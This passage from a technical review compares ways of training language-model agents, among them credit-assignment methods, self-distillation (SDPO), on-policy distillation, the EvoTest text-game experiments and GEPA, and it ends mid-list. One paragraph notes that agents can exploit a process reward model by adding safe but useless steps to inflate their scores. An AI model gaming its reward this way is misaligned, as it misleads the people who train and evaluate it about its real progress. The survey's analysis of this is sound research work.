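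GiGPO did poorly in these experiments. It beat GRPO with the larger Qwen model but scored slightly lower with the smaller one, and on GAIA it scored 13.3% against GRPO's 34.3%. With GiGPO, the smaller model averaged only 6.7 turns per question on BrowseComp-Plus and never opened a document containing key evidence. Discounting may have contributed, since it gives quick successes more reward than thorough searches.

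### Estimating step values directly

The methods above reuse episodes the agent has already produced. Another approach is to estimate the value of a position by running the agent from it several times. VinePPO, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, does this for mathematics. At chosen points in an answer, it lets the model continue K times and averages the results. This average is an unbiased estimate of the position's value under the policy that generates the continuations, and computing it requires no second model to predict value.

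The amount of extra sampling grows quickly for agents. Eight continuations from every turn of a 40-turn episode would take about 6,500 extra turns, or about 160 full episodes. At a 50% success rate, each estimate would still have a standard error of √(0.25/8) ≈ 0.18, nearly as large as the 0.2 advantage of opening the right file in the example at the start. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take 100 continuations per turn. The environment must also return to exactly the same state each time, and Zhang points out that feeding the model the same text does not restore a website or database.

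A process reward model is trained to score individual steps. Math-Shepherd, an early example, created its training labels by sampling continuations from each step and marking the step correct if enough of them reached the right answer. Once trained, the model can score steps in many new episodes without further continuations, but any error it has learned biases its scores, and running more episodes will not remove that bias.

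Agents can also exploit such errors. If the value of a step is the sum of expected future scores, a model can raise that sum by adding safe but useless steps. PURE, another method in the survey, uses the lowest future score instead, so a good step cannot compensate for a bad one.

PPO's critic is also a learned estimate of this kind, and experiments by Feng and colleagues show how much PPO's performance depends on the critic's quality. With the smaller model, PPO reached only 54.4% on ALFWorld, far below GRPO's 72.8%, even though PPO assigns credit more finely. With the larger model, it reached 80.4%, slightly above GRPO's 77.6%.

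Zhang's survey covers 69 papers up to July 2026, of which 56 propose methods that directly change how credit is assigned. These methods give credit to single tokens, groups of reasoning steps, whole turns or separate agents in a team. Some use the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. An exact calculation needs the value of every subset of steps, more than a million for 20 steps, so these methods estimate the Shapley value from samples. SPRO uses less computation by removing one step at a time from a solution and measuring how much less likely a correct answer becomes. The paper reports training 3.4 times as efficient as GRPO on reasoning problems.

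### How much of the gain comes from credit

Four of the methods have results on the same two benchmarks with the same models. The figures are success rates in percent:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B | Learning curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 | |
| GiGPO, dividing by standard deviation | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 | GiGPO alone |
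| GiGPO, without the division | 86.1 | 90.2 | 67.4 | 75.2 | GiGPO alone |
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 | Behavior only |
| ECPO | 92.7 | 91.9 | 71.9 | 74.7 | Against GiGPO |
| BEACON | 91.4 | 94.5 | 75.6 | 79.7 | Against GRPO |

Every method beats GRPO in every column, and most of the gaps are too large to dismiss as chance. The ranking of the newer methods is much less certain. Tan et al. and Li et al. compare their WebShop results only with the version of GiGPO that divides by the standard deviation. With the larger model, neither HCAPO nor ECPO beats the version that omits this division.

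The comparisons also share a baseline. Tan and colleagues took their GRPO scores from Feng and colleagues. Wang and colleagues report GRPO scores that are identical to the decimal, as do Du and colleagues in the test of their curriculum. Much of the evidence therefore depends on the same few GRPO runs, three per setting. With the larger model, the ALFWorld scores from these runs had a standard deviation of 5.2 points. Scores on individual task types can differ considerably between repeated runs. On the two-object tasks, GiGPO scored 76.4% in the original experiments and 91.7% when Li and colleagues ran it with the same model and similar settings.

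GiGPO is the cleanest test of credit assignment because it uses the same episodes and scores as GRPO and adds only information about which states match. However, its discounting favors fast solutions, and GRPO has no such bias. HCAPO adds the model's own judgment, BEACON adds signals of partial progress, and Self-Credit adds both the model's judgment and a way to work beyond the context limit. The gains from these three methods show that the final score leaves out useful information, but they don't show how much better an algorithm could do with that score alone.

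ALFWorld and WebShop also favor step-level methods because their episodes are short (at most 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop), their states recur often, and the agent chooses from a list of permitted actions. A coding agent can write almost any command, so two attempts may never take the same action in the same state. The models are also small, and GRPO already brings them to a success rate at which most groups contain some successes to compare. A new way of dividing credit would do less for an agent that almost never succeeds, unless it also rewards partial progress, as BEACON does.

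Training still takes many episodes even when individual steps receive separate credit. BEACON took 50 iterations to reach 60% success on ALFWorld, which would be 6,400 episodes if it used 128 per iteration, as the GiGPO experiments did.

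## Experiments that turn text feedback into a denser training signal

GRPO updates a model's weights using gradients computed from a single score per episode. Either the gradient updates or the single score could make it slow. To separate these possible causes, some researchers have kept the gradient updates but replaced the score with a signal for every token, computed from information GRPO discards, such as an error message. If training then needs far fewer attempts, the single score was the main obstacle.

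### How SDPO works

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). It relies on the fact that a model can often find a mistake in its own work after reading an error message. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model attempts a question x several times.
2. The environment returns feedback f on each answer y, such as a runtime error. If another attempt at the question succeeded, f contains that solution too.
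3. The same model, now acting as a teacher, receives the question together with f and computes how probable it finds each token of the original answer. It writes nothing new, so it can process all the tokens in parallel.
4. Training moves the model's predictions without f towards the teacher's predictions.

The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is

L(θ) = Σ_t D_KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ stopgrad[ π_θ(· | x, f, y_<t) ] )

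where y_<t is the answer up to token t. "Stopgrad" holds the teacher's predictions fixed, because otherwise training could also reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

Reducing this loss amounts to a policy gradient in which every candidate token v at every position t has its own advantage:

A_t(v) = log [ π_θ(v | x, f, y_<t) / π_θ(v | x, y_<t) ]

In one of the paper's examples, the model has to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n. It writes "range(1, n + 1)", and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose that after the "n", the model gave "+ 1" a probability of 0.9 and a closing bracket 0.1, and that the feedback reverses these probabilities. The advantages are then −2.2 for "+ 1" and +2.2 for the bracket, while a word like "return" gets almost zero. SDPO therefore makes the bracket more probable, even though the model didn't write it there. GRPO would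 give every token in the answer the same advantage.

In the coding experiments, SDPO computed an advantage for each of the 20 most probable tokens at every position and one for all other tokens combined, so a 500-token answer received 10,500 advantages. These all come from the feedback and what the model already knew, so they aren't 10,500 independent pieces of information.

In practice the teacher is a slightly different copy of the model. When Hübotter and colleagues kept the teacher's weights identical to the student's, training eventually diverged and accuracy peaked at 36.1%. Accuracy reached 49.3% with a teacher whose weights were a slow-moving average of the student's, and 48.8% with a teacher frozen at its initial weights.

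### Results on coding and science questions

The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on the 131 programming problems of LiveCodeBench v6, with eight attempts at each of 32 problems per update. After 80 updates, or about 20,000 attempts, SDPO raised accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts.

SDPO uses more information than GRPO and gives each token its own signal. To separate these effects, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages into one number per answer. This version beat GRPO but did worse than full SDPO, so some of the improvement came from judging the whole answer better rather than from assigning credit to individual tokens.

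SDPO's score after 60 updates depended heavily on the kind of feedback. Training with only error messages and other output from the environment reached 39.9%, slightly below GRPO's final score. Training with only the model's own successful solutions reached 42.6%, and combining the two reached 48.3%. Most of SDPO's lead over GRPO in this experiment depended on having a successful attempt to show the teacher.

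In science and tool-use tasks, the environment returned only a score, so successful attempts were the only feedback. After five hours of training, SDPO averaged about 70% across two models and five subjects, compared with 67% for GRPO. The biggest difference was in chemistry with Olmo3-7B-Instruct, where SDPO matched GRPO's five-hour result in 50 minutes. In biology, GRPO finished ahead with both models.

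Reducing the number of attempts does not reduce computation by the same proportion, because the teacher also has to process every answer. Hübotter and colleagues found this overhead small when answers are long. *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review by Robert and Qader (2026), cites 20.6 seconds per update for OPSD, a closely related method, compared with 11.2 for GRPO.

### Learning before the first success

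Unlike GRPO, SDPO can learn from error messages before any attempt at a problem succeeds. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on 19 hard problems by training a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each, with 16 attempts per update. They compared SDPO with repeated sampling from the unchanged model and with an in-context method that kept feedback from earlier attempts in the model's input.

On the nine hardest problems, the unchanged model had less than a 3% chance of finding a solution in 64 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for the in-context method. On one problem, SDPO found a solution after 321 attempts and 20 updates, while neither alternative found one in 2,750 attempts.

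SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as the alternatives to reach a 22% chance of success on these nine problems. The average reduction was much smaller. With unsolved runs counted as 2,750 attempts, SDPO averaged 1,739 attempts and repeated sampling averaged 2,180. Repeated sampling was faster on eight of the 19 problems.

At the start, the teacher could not solve 15 of the 19 problems, even with feedback on an earlier attempt. SDPO still solved some of these 15 through many small corrections, although the model could not solve them after reading the feedback once. Gradient updates can therefore make progress from failures alone, but usually not quickly.

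### A retest on unseen problems

In the coding experiment, Hübotter and colleagues trained and tested on the same 131 problems, which is an important limitation. They used a random half of each problem's tests for training and all the tests for the final evaluation. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead trained on half the problems and tested on the other half. They ran each method for 200 updates with four random seeds.

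| Model | Change on unseen problems, GRPO / SDPO (points) | Alignment with the useful direction, GRPO / SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 / −2.5 | +0.12 / −0.17 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 / −0.5 | +0.07 / +0.01 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 / −9.9 | +0.42 / +0.06 |

SDPO made all three models worse on new problems. On the training problems, it was ahead of GRPO after 80 updates, as in the original experiment, but GRPO overtook it on both Qwen models after about 160 updates. The models trained with SDPO usually passed hidden tests for the training problems, so they had learned to solve those problems without getting better at programming in general. The training set had only about 65 problems, which makes memorization likely, but training with GRPO on the same set improved results on new problems.

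The last column of the table suggests why. It gives the cosine similarity between each method's gradient at the start of training and an estimate of the gradient that would raise the reward on unseen problems. A value of 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. SDPO's gradients were nearly identical from seed to seed, with a noise measure of at most 0.05, compared with 1.97 to 4.11 for GRPO. But they were less well aligned with the estimated gradient than GRPO's on every model, and on Qwen3-8B they pointed away from it. SDPO's gradients therefore had less variance but more bias, and sampling more attempts would not remove that bias.

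The science results held up better because both studies tested on questions not used in training. Adhinarta and colleagues also found that SDPO learned faster at first in biology, chemistry and physics. By 200 updates, SDPO and GRPO had nearly equal averages across the four sciences and tool use (66.1% and 67.0%). However, training on one science with SDPO lowered average accuracy in the other subjects by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it slightly. SDPO's results on streams of related tasks are also mixed.

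### How the teacher can mislead

A self-teacher has more information than the student but no more skill. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that a teacher with rich information about the answer expresses less uncertainty. The student copies this confidence without having the information that justified it. This speeds up learning on familiar problems but hurts performance on new ones, where it helps to doubt a first idea and change course. They measured drops in mathematical performance of up to 40%.

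The teacher may also make little use of the extra information. OPSD gives the teacher a reference solution, and on Qwen3-8B this raised the average score on three mathematics competitions from 63.1% to 65.0%. Adhinarta and colleagues got 65.1% when they gave the teacher the solution to a different problem and 65.3% when they gave it no solution, so the small improvement evidently didn't come from the content of the solutions.

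Weaker models benefit less from SDPO. In the original coding experiments, SDPO beat GRPO by a large margin with Qwen3-8B and a slight one with the smallest Qwen3 models, but did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports that when SDPO was used to train Qwen3-8B-Base, the version of the model without instruction training, on mathematics, the model's score fell to zero within 20 updates.

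One remedy is to use the teacher only on questions where every attempt fails. *I-SDPO* (2026) does this, switching from distillation to group-relative rewards once an attempt succeeds. With Qwen3-8B, it averaged 70.3% on four science subjects, 4.6 points above SDPO and 13.6 above GRPO. The gap over GRPO is probably inflated, because Adhinarta and colleagues' GRPO runs averaged 67.1% with the same model and subjects, about ten points above the baseline in *I-SDPO*. The lead over SDPO is better evidence that the teacher is most useful early on.

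### Agents that take many turns

These experiments mostly involved single answers, and distillation alone works badly for agents. In *AgentOPSD*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, where it reached 32.8% with OPSD and 81.2% with GRPO. On questions that the agent had to answer with a search engine, OPSD reduced accuracy from 33.9% before training to 6.2%.

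Their own method, AgentOPSD, keeps GRPO's advantage and uses the teacher only to divide it among the turns. The teacher receives a written skill c⁺, a description of useful subgoals and actions that the training system retrieves from a library by keyword. The evidence from turn k is

e_k = log [ π(a_k | s_k, c⁺) / π(a_k | s_k) ]

which is positive if the skill makes the agent's action more probable. The algorithm adds this to the evidence from earlier turns and updates an estimate of the chance of success:

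E_k = 0.95 E_(k−1) + e_k

B_k = σ( logit(B_0) + E_k )

B_0 is the group's success rate, logit converts a probability to log-odds, and σ converts log-odds back to a probability. A turn's importance is the change it makes to B. If the group succeeds half the time and the first two turns each contribute evidence of 1, B rises from 0.50 to 0.73 and then to 0.88. The second turn gets less credit because success already looked likely.

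Turns that raise B more than average receive a larger share of the positive advantage in a successful episode and a smaller penalty in a failed one. AgentOPSD multiplies each turn's advantage by a number between 0.9 and 1.1, so the adjustment is modest.

AgentOPSD reached 89.1% on ALFWorld with the same 19,200 episodes as GRPO. It scored 79.7% on WebShop against GRPO's 72.6%, and 49.2% on the search questions against 42.0%. GRPO had no access to the skills, but how the algorithm used them evidently mattered, because adding OPSD's loss to GRPO's, with the same skills, gave only 80.4% on ALFWorld.

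It is less clear that the running estimate of success is responsible. A rival method that scores each turn separately reached 88.4%. Changing the factor from 0.95 to 0.9 lowered AgentOPSD's score to 82.0%, but 0.8 gave 85.2%. This irregular pattern suggests that scores vary by several points by chance. GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state, had reached 90.8% on ALFWorld without any written skills, though in separate experiments.

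Unlike SDPO, AgentOPSD also cannot learn before the first success, because until then it has no GRPO advantage to divide. *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) instead distills directly, with separate extra information for each turn, so it can also learn from failed episodes.

### What a stronger teacher makes possible

A separate, more capable model can also act as the teacher. In the method that Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes, the student writes an answer and the teacher computes the probability of each token in it. The advantage of token y_t is

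A_t = log π_teacher(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_student(y_t | x, y_<t)

In one example, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as an arithmetic problem and failed to account for melting. The teacher gave the largest penalties to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. It gave almost no penalty to the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the preceding text.

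On-policy distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines cites results from Qwen3's developers, who started with a model that scored 55.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Developers now use on-policy distillation at scale. For example, NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten specialized teachers, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026).

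Another experiment by Thinking Machines gives the most direct evidence on whether gradient learning is inherently slow. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with 70 updates of reinforcement learning, then distilled the trained model into a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched the trained model's AIME score in fewer than ten updates. Distillation also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches, so in total it used 50 to 100 times less computation than reinforcement learning.

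Both runs started from the same weights, used gradient updates and reached about the same score, so gradient learning itself didn't require the first run's extra updates. Thinking Machines attributes most of the compute used in reinforcement learning to search, the attempts needed to find which strategies work. Distillation skipped this search only because the first run had already done it, so distillation can't avoid the search on a task that no available model can do.

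A model can therefore learn quickly when it has a reliable target for each token, so the claim that gradient-based learning is inherently data-hungry is too strong. Even this faster learning took many attempts. When Thinking Machines trained a student model on a single mathematics problem, the student needed 5,120 attempts to roughly match its teacher. An agent facing an unfamiliar task has no such teacher, and SDPO's results on unseen problems show that the agent's own reading of the feedback is not yet a dependable substitute.

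## Repeated attempts at one task: the Jericho game experiments

Written feedback can also be used to change an agent's prompt instead of its weights. *EvoTest* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at ICLR 2026, compares this approach with online reinforcement learning on text-adventure games. It concludes that reinforcement learning is too slow and too wasteful of data for an agent that gets only a few dozen attempts.

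### The test

The games come from Jericho, a collection of interactive fiction. The player types commands such as "unlock door with key", reads what happens, and earns points for some commands. He et al. chose six games (Detective, Library, Zork1, Zork3, Balances and Temple) for their Jericho Test-Time Learning (J-TTL) benchmark. An agent plays one game for 50 episodes of at most 110 commands each. Every episode starts from the same state, so a lasting rise in the score must come from what the agent kept from earlier episodes.

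The benchmark's score is

AUC = [ R(1) + R(2) + … + R(K) ] / (K × R_max)

where R(e) is the number of points in episode e, K is 50 and R_max is the most the game offers. AUC stands for the area under the learning curve, but it is simply the average score as a fraction of the maximum. An agent that earns nothing for 25 episodes and full marks for the next 25 gets 0.5. If it earned full marks from the sixth episode onward, it would get 0.9. The measure therefore favors agents that learn early.

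### How EvoTest changes the agent between episodes

EvoTest uses two models. An actor plays the episode, and an analyst, OpenAI's o3 in the main experiments, then reads the whole transcript and proposes new configurations for the actor. A configuration has four parts:

- The prompt. The analyst writes a walkthrough of the actions that scored points or proved necessary, a list of actions to avoid and, if the agent has not yet won, a plan for further exploration.
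- The memory, a table of situations, the actions that scored there and the points they earned. When the actor returns to a recorded situation, the system can add the successful action to its input as a hint.
- The settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the actor's choices are. The analyst raises it if the actor was stuck in a loop and lowers it if the actor strayed from a good plan.
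- The tool routines. These are a short Python program that picks out milestones from the game's text, and a rule for when the actor should consult its memory.

The system then has to choose between the configuration it has just used and the new variants. It picks the one with the highest value of

μ + β √( log N / (1 + n) )

where μ is the configuration's average score so far, n is the number of times the system has tried it, N is the number of episodes played and β sets how much the system explores. This is an upper-confidence rule: the second term is a bonus for configurations with little evidence behind them. Suppose that β is 0.5, the agent has played ten episodes, and an untried variant starts with an average of 0. The variant's total is 0.76. A configuration tried four times has a bonus of 0.34, so the system keeps it if its average is 0.6 and replaces it if its average is 0.3.

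He and colleagues describe the rule as a safety net that lets the system return to a reliable configuration when a new one fails. The published formula doesn't quite allow this, because it compares the configuration just played only with its own variants, not with the configuration before it. The code may work differently. The README of their public repository lists a setting whose name suggests that it restores the best configuration after a drop in score, and another that freezes a prompt once it has won.

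Rewriting the prompt mattered most. On Detective, EvoTest's score fell from 0.94 to 0.52 when He and colleagues removed prompt rewriting, to 0.68 when the system chose configurations greedily instead of by the upper-confidence rule, and to 0.82 without the memory. Removing the changes to settings or tool routines lowered the score by 0.05 or less.

### One game from the first prompt to the last

In Library, the player must get a biography of Graham Nelson from a locked rare books room. The prompt for episode 0 was "Explore systematically and examine objects to make progress." With this prompt, the actor found the book but could not get past the security alarm at the exit. It wrongly treated the rare books room as the cause of the alarm and kept going back to relock it.

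The analyst used that one transcript to write a six-step procedure for episode 1. The actor was to ask the librarian about the book, exchange its ID card for a key, fetch the biography, lock the room and return the key. Getting the key and taking the book each earn five points, so a single episode had produced a procedure worth ten points. The prompt also listed places the actor had not explored, including a computer room.

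By episode 3, the prompt included the exact wording the game accepts. It also included an instruction to check the book out with the attendant and leave without setting off the alarm. The analyst had apparently guessed this and listed it among the proven steps. The prompt for episode 11 omits it and covers the computer room instead, where asking a technician about the gates earns two points and examining the printers yields an encyclopedia worth five. Giving the encyclopedia to the librarian earns two more, bringing the total to 19.

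The prompt for episode 49 adds a five-point book on the second-floor shelves and a warning that any interaction with the security gates causes endless clarifying questions. The recipe was worth 10 points after one episode, 19 by the twelfth and 24 by the fiftieth, so it improved fastest at the start.

A prompt can carry an untested idea into the next attempt, which a policy gradient can't do because it adjusts only actions the agent has taken. For example, the analyst listed the computer room as worth exploring before the actor had scored any points there, and this led to nine points.

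The case study is less convincing where He and colleagues present the question to the technician as an action with no immediate reward, which would be hard to discover with ordinary reinforcement learning. The prompts for episodes 11 and 49 both record two points for it. They also report that EvoTest was the only method to win Detective and Library. But the last Library prompt still ends with a list of unexplored areas, which the analyst was told to include only if the agent had not yet won, so in the run they print, the agent had probably not won before the final episode.

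### The scores

He et al. compared EvoTest with nine other learning methods and an agent that never learns. In the table, the agents with fixed weights use Gemini 2.5 Flash as the actor, while the two methods that update weights train Qwen3-32B.

| Method | What it carries into the next episode | Detective | Library | Average of the other four | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Nothing | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
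| Full-history memory | Transcripts of past episodes, dropping the oldest when the input is full | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Retrieval | Passages from past episodes that resemble the current situation | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Summary | A running summary of all episodes | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Reflexion | Written critiques of past failures, with plans to avoid them | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
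| TextGrad | A prompt edited in response to a model's criticism | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Promptbreeder | A population of prompts, altered and recombined | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| EvoPrompt | A population of prompts, altered and recombined | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Online supervised tuning | Weights trained to imitate the agent's own actions | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Online GRPO | Weights trained on the game's rewards | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
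| EvoTest | Prompt, memory, settings and tool routines | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.47 |

EvoTest scored highest on every game, but the table doesn't show that text-based methods generally beat weight updates. GRPO, which updates weights, did better than full-history memory, retrieval and summaries, and was close behind TextGrad and Reflexion. On Balances it scored 0.30, level with Reflexion and ahead of TextGrad (0.16), Promptbreeder (0.23) and EvoPrompt (0.24).

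Raw transcripts of past attempts helped little. The memory agent had as many of them in its input as would fit, but barely improved on the agent that never learned. Reflexion started from the same kind of transcripts and scored more than twice as high, because a model had first worked out what went wrong and what to try next.

About three-quarters of EvoTest's total lead over GRPO comes from Detective and Library. On the other four games, EvoTest averages 0.28 and GRPO averages 0.21. The limit of 110 commands may partly explain these low averages, since it can put much of a large game out of reach. *PriorZero* (2026), which trains agents on some of the same games, allows 100 steps for Detective but 500 for Zork1. EvoTest scored only 0.14 on Zork1, and 0.24 with the more capable GPT-5.1 as the actor.

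The Detective score is hard to reconcile with the examples He and colleagues print. An average of 0.94 means that the agent lost the equivalent of only three full episodes out of 50. Yet the prompt for episode 22 still describes only part of the route, and the agent wastes turns because it doesn't know how to phrase a command. The prompt for episode 49 gives 330 of 360 points as the expected score, and an agent that earned 330 points in every episode would average only 0.92. Either the examples come from a run in which the agent learned more slowly, or the calculation used a different maximum.

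GRPO was also much slower between episodes. An update took 5 to 10 minutes on four H100 GPUs, compared with 20 to 30 seconds for EvoTest, which needed one call to the analyst. Over the 49 gaps in a session, that adds up to about four to eight hours for GRPO and 16 to 25 minutes for EvoTest, not counting the games themselves. These figures measure waiting time, not sample efficiency, since both methods had the same 50 episodes. They also don't compare total computation, because they leave out the OpenAI hardware that runs o3.

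### The same model on both sides

The main table compares different models as well as different learning methods. He and colleagues therefore repeated the test on three games with EvoTest also using Qwen3-32B as its actor. They also varied the analyst while keeping Gemini as the actor.

| Method | Actor | Analyst | Detective | Zork1 | Balances | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoTest | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o3 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
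| EvoTest | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-32B | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| EvoTest | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| EvoTest | Qwen3-32B | o3 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| GRPO | Qwen3-32B | None | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

When both methods use the same actor, EvoTest still leads GRPO by 0.40 to 0.31, but nearly 80% of the gap comes from one game, Detective. The two methods score almost the same on Balances. EvoTest also still uses o3 to read its transcripts, while GRPO has no help from a stronger model.

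The final version of the paper adds the fairest comparison, in which Qwen3-32B is both actor and analyst. EvoTest's average then falls to 0.35, and GRPO is ahead on Balances. EvoTest's lead over GRPO is 57% in the headline result, about 30% when both methods share an actor, and about 13% when no stronger model is involved. Much of the headline gap comes from having a capable model read the transcript. That helps anyone who can use such a model, but it is weak evidence on whether gradient updates are slow.

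These games have also been public for decades, and walkthroughs of the best known are easy to find. An analyst that recognized a game could use information from pretraining as well as the transcript. The mistaken advice in the Library prompts suggests that o3 was not just reproducing a memorized solution there, but none of the comparisons rules out some help from pretraining.

### What the GRPO agent learned from

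He and colleagues describe a GRPO agent that updates its weights after every episode, using that episode's actions and rewards. A single episode would be a group of one, from which standard GRPO learns nothing. Their agent probably learned something, since it scored 0.55 on Detective, compared with 0.21 for an unadapted Gemini, so it must have compared the episode's rewards with something else. For example, it might have compared rewards at different steps of the same episode, or played extra episodes that did not count towards the 50.

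The paper gives no group size, even in its final version. The public code doesn't settle this, because the README lists only five agents (EvoTest, memory, summary, retrieval and a simple baseline), none of which updates weights. The supervised baseline is also unclear. In one passage, He and colleagues write that it has no good data to learn from after a failed episode, which suggests that it imitates only successes. In another, they say it imitates the whole latest episode, including mistakes.

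If GRPO were run normally, with groups of eight attempts, 50 episodes would allow at most six updates, each with a fresh group. Feng and colleagues trained with GRPO for 19,200 episodes on ALFWorld and WebShop. Better settings alone are therefore unlikely to make GRPO learn a game as quickly as EvoTest learned Detective. The experiment is good evidence that an agent with only 50 attempts shouldn't rely on this kind of weight update. But it doesn't show how GRPO would compare after 5,000 episodes, or what it could achieve with a proper group at each update.

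The comparison also changes two things at once. EvoTest learns from the transcript and stores the result as text, while GRPO learns from numerical rewards and stores the result in weights. SDPO would help separate the effects of these differences because it trains the weights on written feedback, but the baselines include neither SDPO nor GEPA, the prompt-rewriting method.

These games give points during play, so delayed reward is only part of the difficulty. Near the end of Detective, six consecutive commands earn a total of 150 points. EvoTest's memory depends on these intermediate points because it records the actions that came immediately before a rise in the score. If the game had given one score at the end, the memory could have recorded only the last command of each successful episode. The prompt would have been affected less, because the analyst can often recognize progress, such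 as finding a key, from the story.

A later experiment by some of the same researchers keeps the reward but drops the gradient. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, introduce a method called JitRL. After each episode, a model scores every step, and the system stores each situation and action with the discounted sum of the scores that followed. When the agent meets a similar situation, JitRL averages the stored returns for each action and subtracts the average over all actions to estimate the advantage, Â. It then adjusts the model's preference z for each candidate action:

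z′ = z + β Â

If β is 1 and one action's advantage is 1 higher than another's, the ratio of the first action's probability to the second's immediately grows by a factor of about 2.7. A policy gradient would make such a change gradually, through many small steps. When both methods used Qwen3-32B, JitRL beat GRPO on Library, Zork1 and Zork3. Reward-based learning can therefore be fast when the agent applies its estimates directly instead of training them into the weights. However, this comparison shares some weaknesses with the EvoTest one. GRPO again updated after each episode, and only JitRL had a model to score individual steps.

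### Learning a route or learning to play

Because the game restarts identically on each attempt, an agent can succeed by memorizing a sequence of commands, and EvoTest's prompts increasingly relied on such sequences. The last prompt for Detective begins with an instruction to the actor to follow an exact sequence. The EvoTest paper lists overfitting to a single task among the method's limitations.

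Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Should EARN Their Credit*, show that an agent can do very well at the end of a session by replaying memorized actions, with its language model making few of the decisions. Their method, EARN, learns from stored action credits for most of a session, then replays its best recorded route in the final episodes. During replay, it sends the stored commands straight to the game and calls the language model for suggestions only when the situation doesn't match the recording. They tested EARN on five Jericho games in sessions of 30, 50 and 70 episodes. In the last four episodes, replay eliminated 79% to 86% of the usual calls for suggestions, and EARN had the best or equal-best average score in 14 of the 15 combinations of game and session length.

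Sun and colleagues also find that such agents stop improving partly because a method that rewards past success keeps favoring actions that earned points before. The agent can then collect the same points in every episode without going further. EARN gives less credit for reaching a score the agent has already reached several times, and more for actions that take it higher.

EvoTest lost its advantage over simpler methods when Li, Lin and colleagues tested it on WebArena, a set of realistic websites where the agent gets five attempts at each task and either succeeds or fails. EvoTest succeeded in 39.2% of attempts, compared with 35.6% for an agent that never learned, 41.1% for Reflexion, 41.4% for a plain memory of past episodes and about 47% for JitRL. On the Jericho games, EvoTest had scored more than three times as much as plain memory. The reversal could have several explanations. Five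 attempts leave little time to refine a walkthrough, and EvoTest's memory has no intermediate points to record when the result is only pass or fail. The analyst model also changed, since Li, Lin and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash for their methods without weight updates.

Weight updates can also work on a single Jericho game when they have a better signal. *PriorZero* trains a language model alongside a world model, a second network that learns to predict the game's responses and rewards. On Detective, Zork1 and two other games, the language model improved over successive rounds of fine-tuning on the world model's value estimates, although its score dipped at the start of each round. This supports the view that GRPO's difficulty lies partly in its signal. It does not show that fast learning is possible in 50 episodes, because the world model also has to be trained on gameplay.

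Knowing the route through Library doesn't help in Balances, and J-TTL doesn't test whether anything carries over between games. Skill at learning from failed attempts might carry over. *Meta-TTL* (2026) trains this skill by adapting the agent that writes guidance between episodes, then tests it on games outside the training set. In one six-episode session of Balances, which was not a training game, the score rose from 10 to 25. After the first episode, the new guidance kept the two commands that had earned points and a rule confirmed during play, that the player must learn a spell before casting it. It also suggested trying a spell that gives animals wings, casting it on a nearby horse and then riding the horse. When a later guess about adding a coin to one side of a balance failed, the guidance agent checked that the player had followed its instructions exactly, concluded that the idea was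 wrong and dropped it. One session can't show how reliable this is, but the progress didn't depend on a route memorized in training.

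## Prompt evolution and stored lessons against GRPO on fixed training sets

When a method trains on a fixed set of examples and is tested on different ones, it can't benefit from memorizing routes, as EvoTest did. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used this design for the best-known comparison between rewriting prompts and training weights with GRPO. Its prompt optimizer, also called GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), scored higher than GRPO on five of six tasks with far fewer rollouts.

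### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

GEPA can improve a system that calls a language model several times, with a separate prompt for each call. HotpotQA, for example, is a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles. One prompt in the system summarizes search results and another writes the next search query. GEPA scores the starting prompts on a validation set, then repeats these steps:

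1. Pick one version of the system from those kept so far and run it on three training examples.
2. Collect the model's outputs, the scores and any written feedback from the grader.
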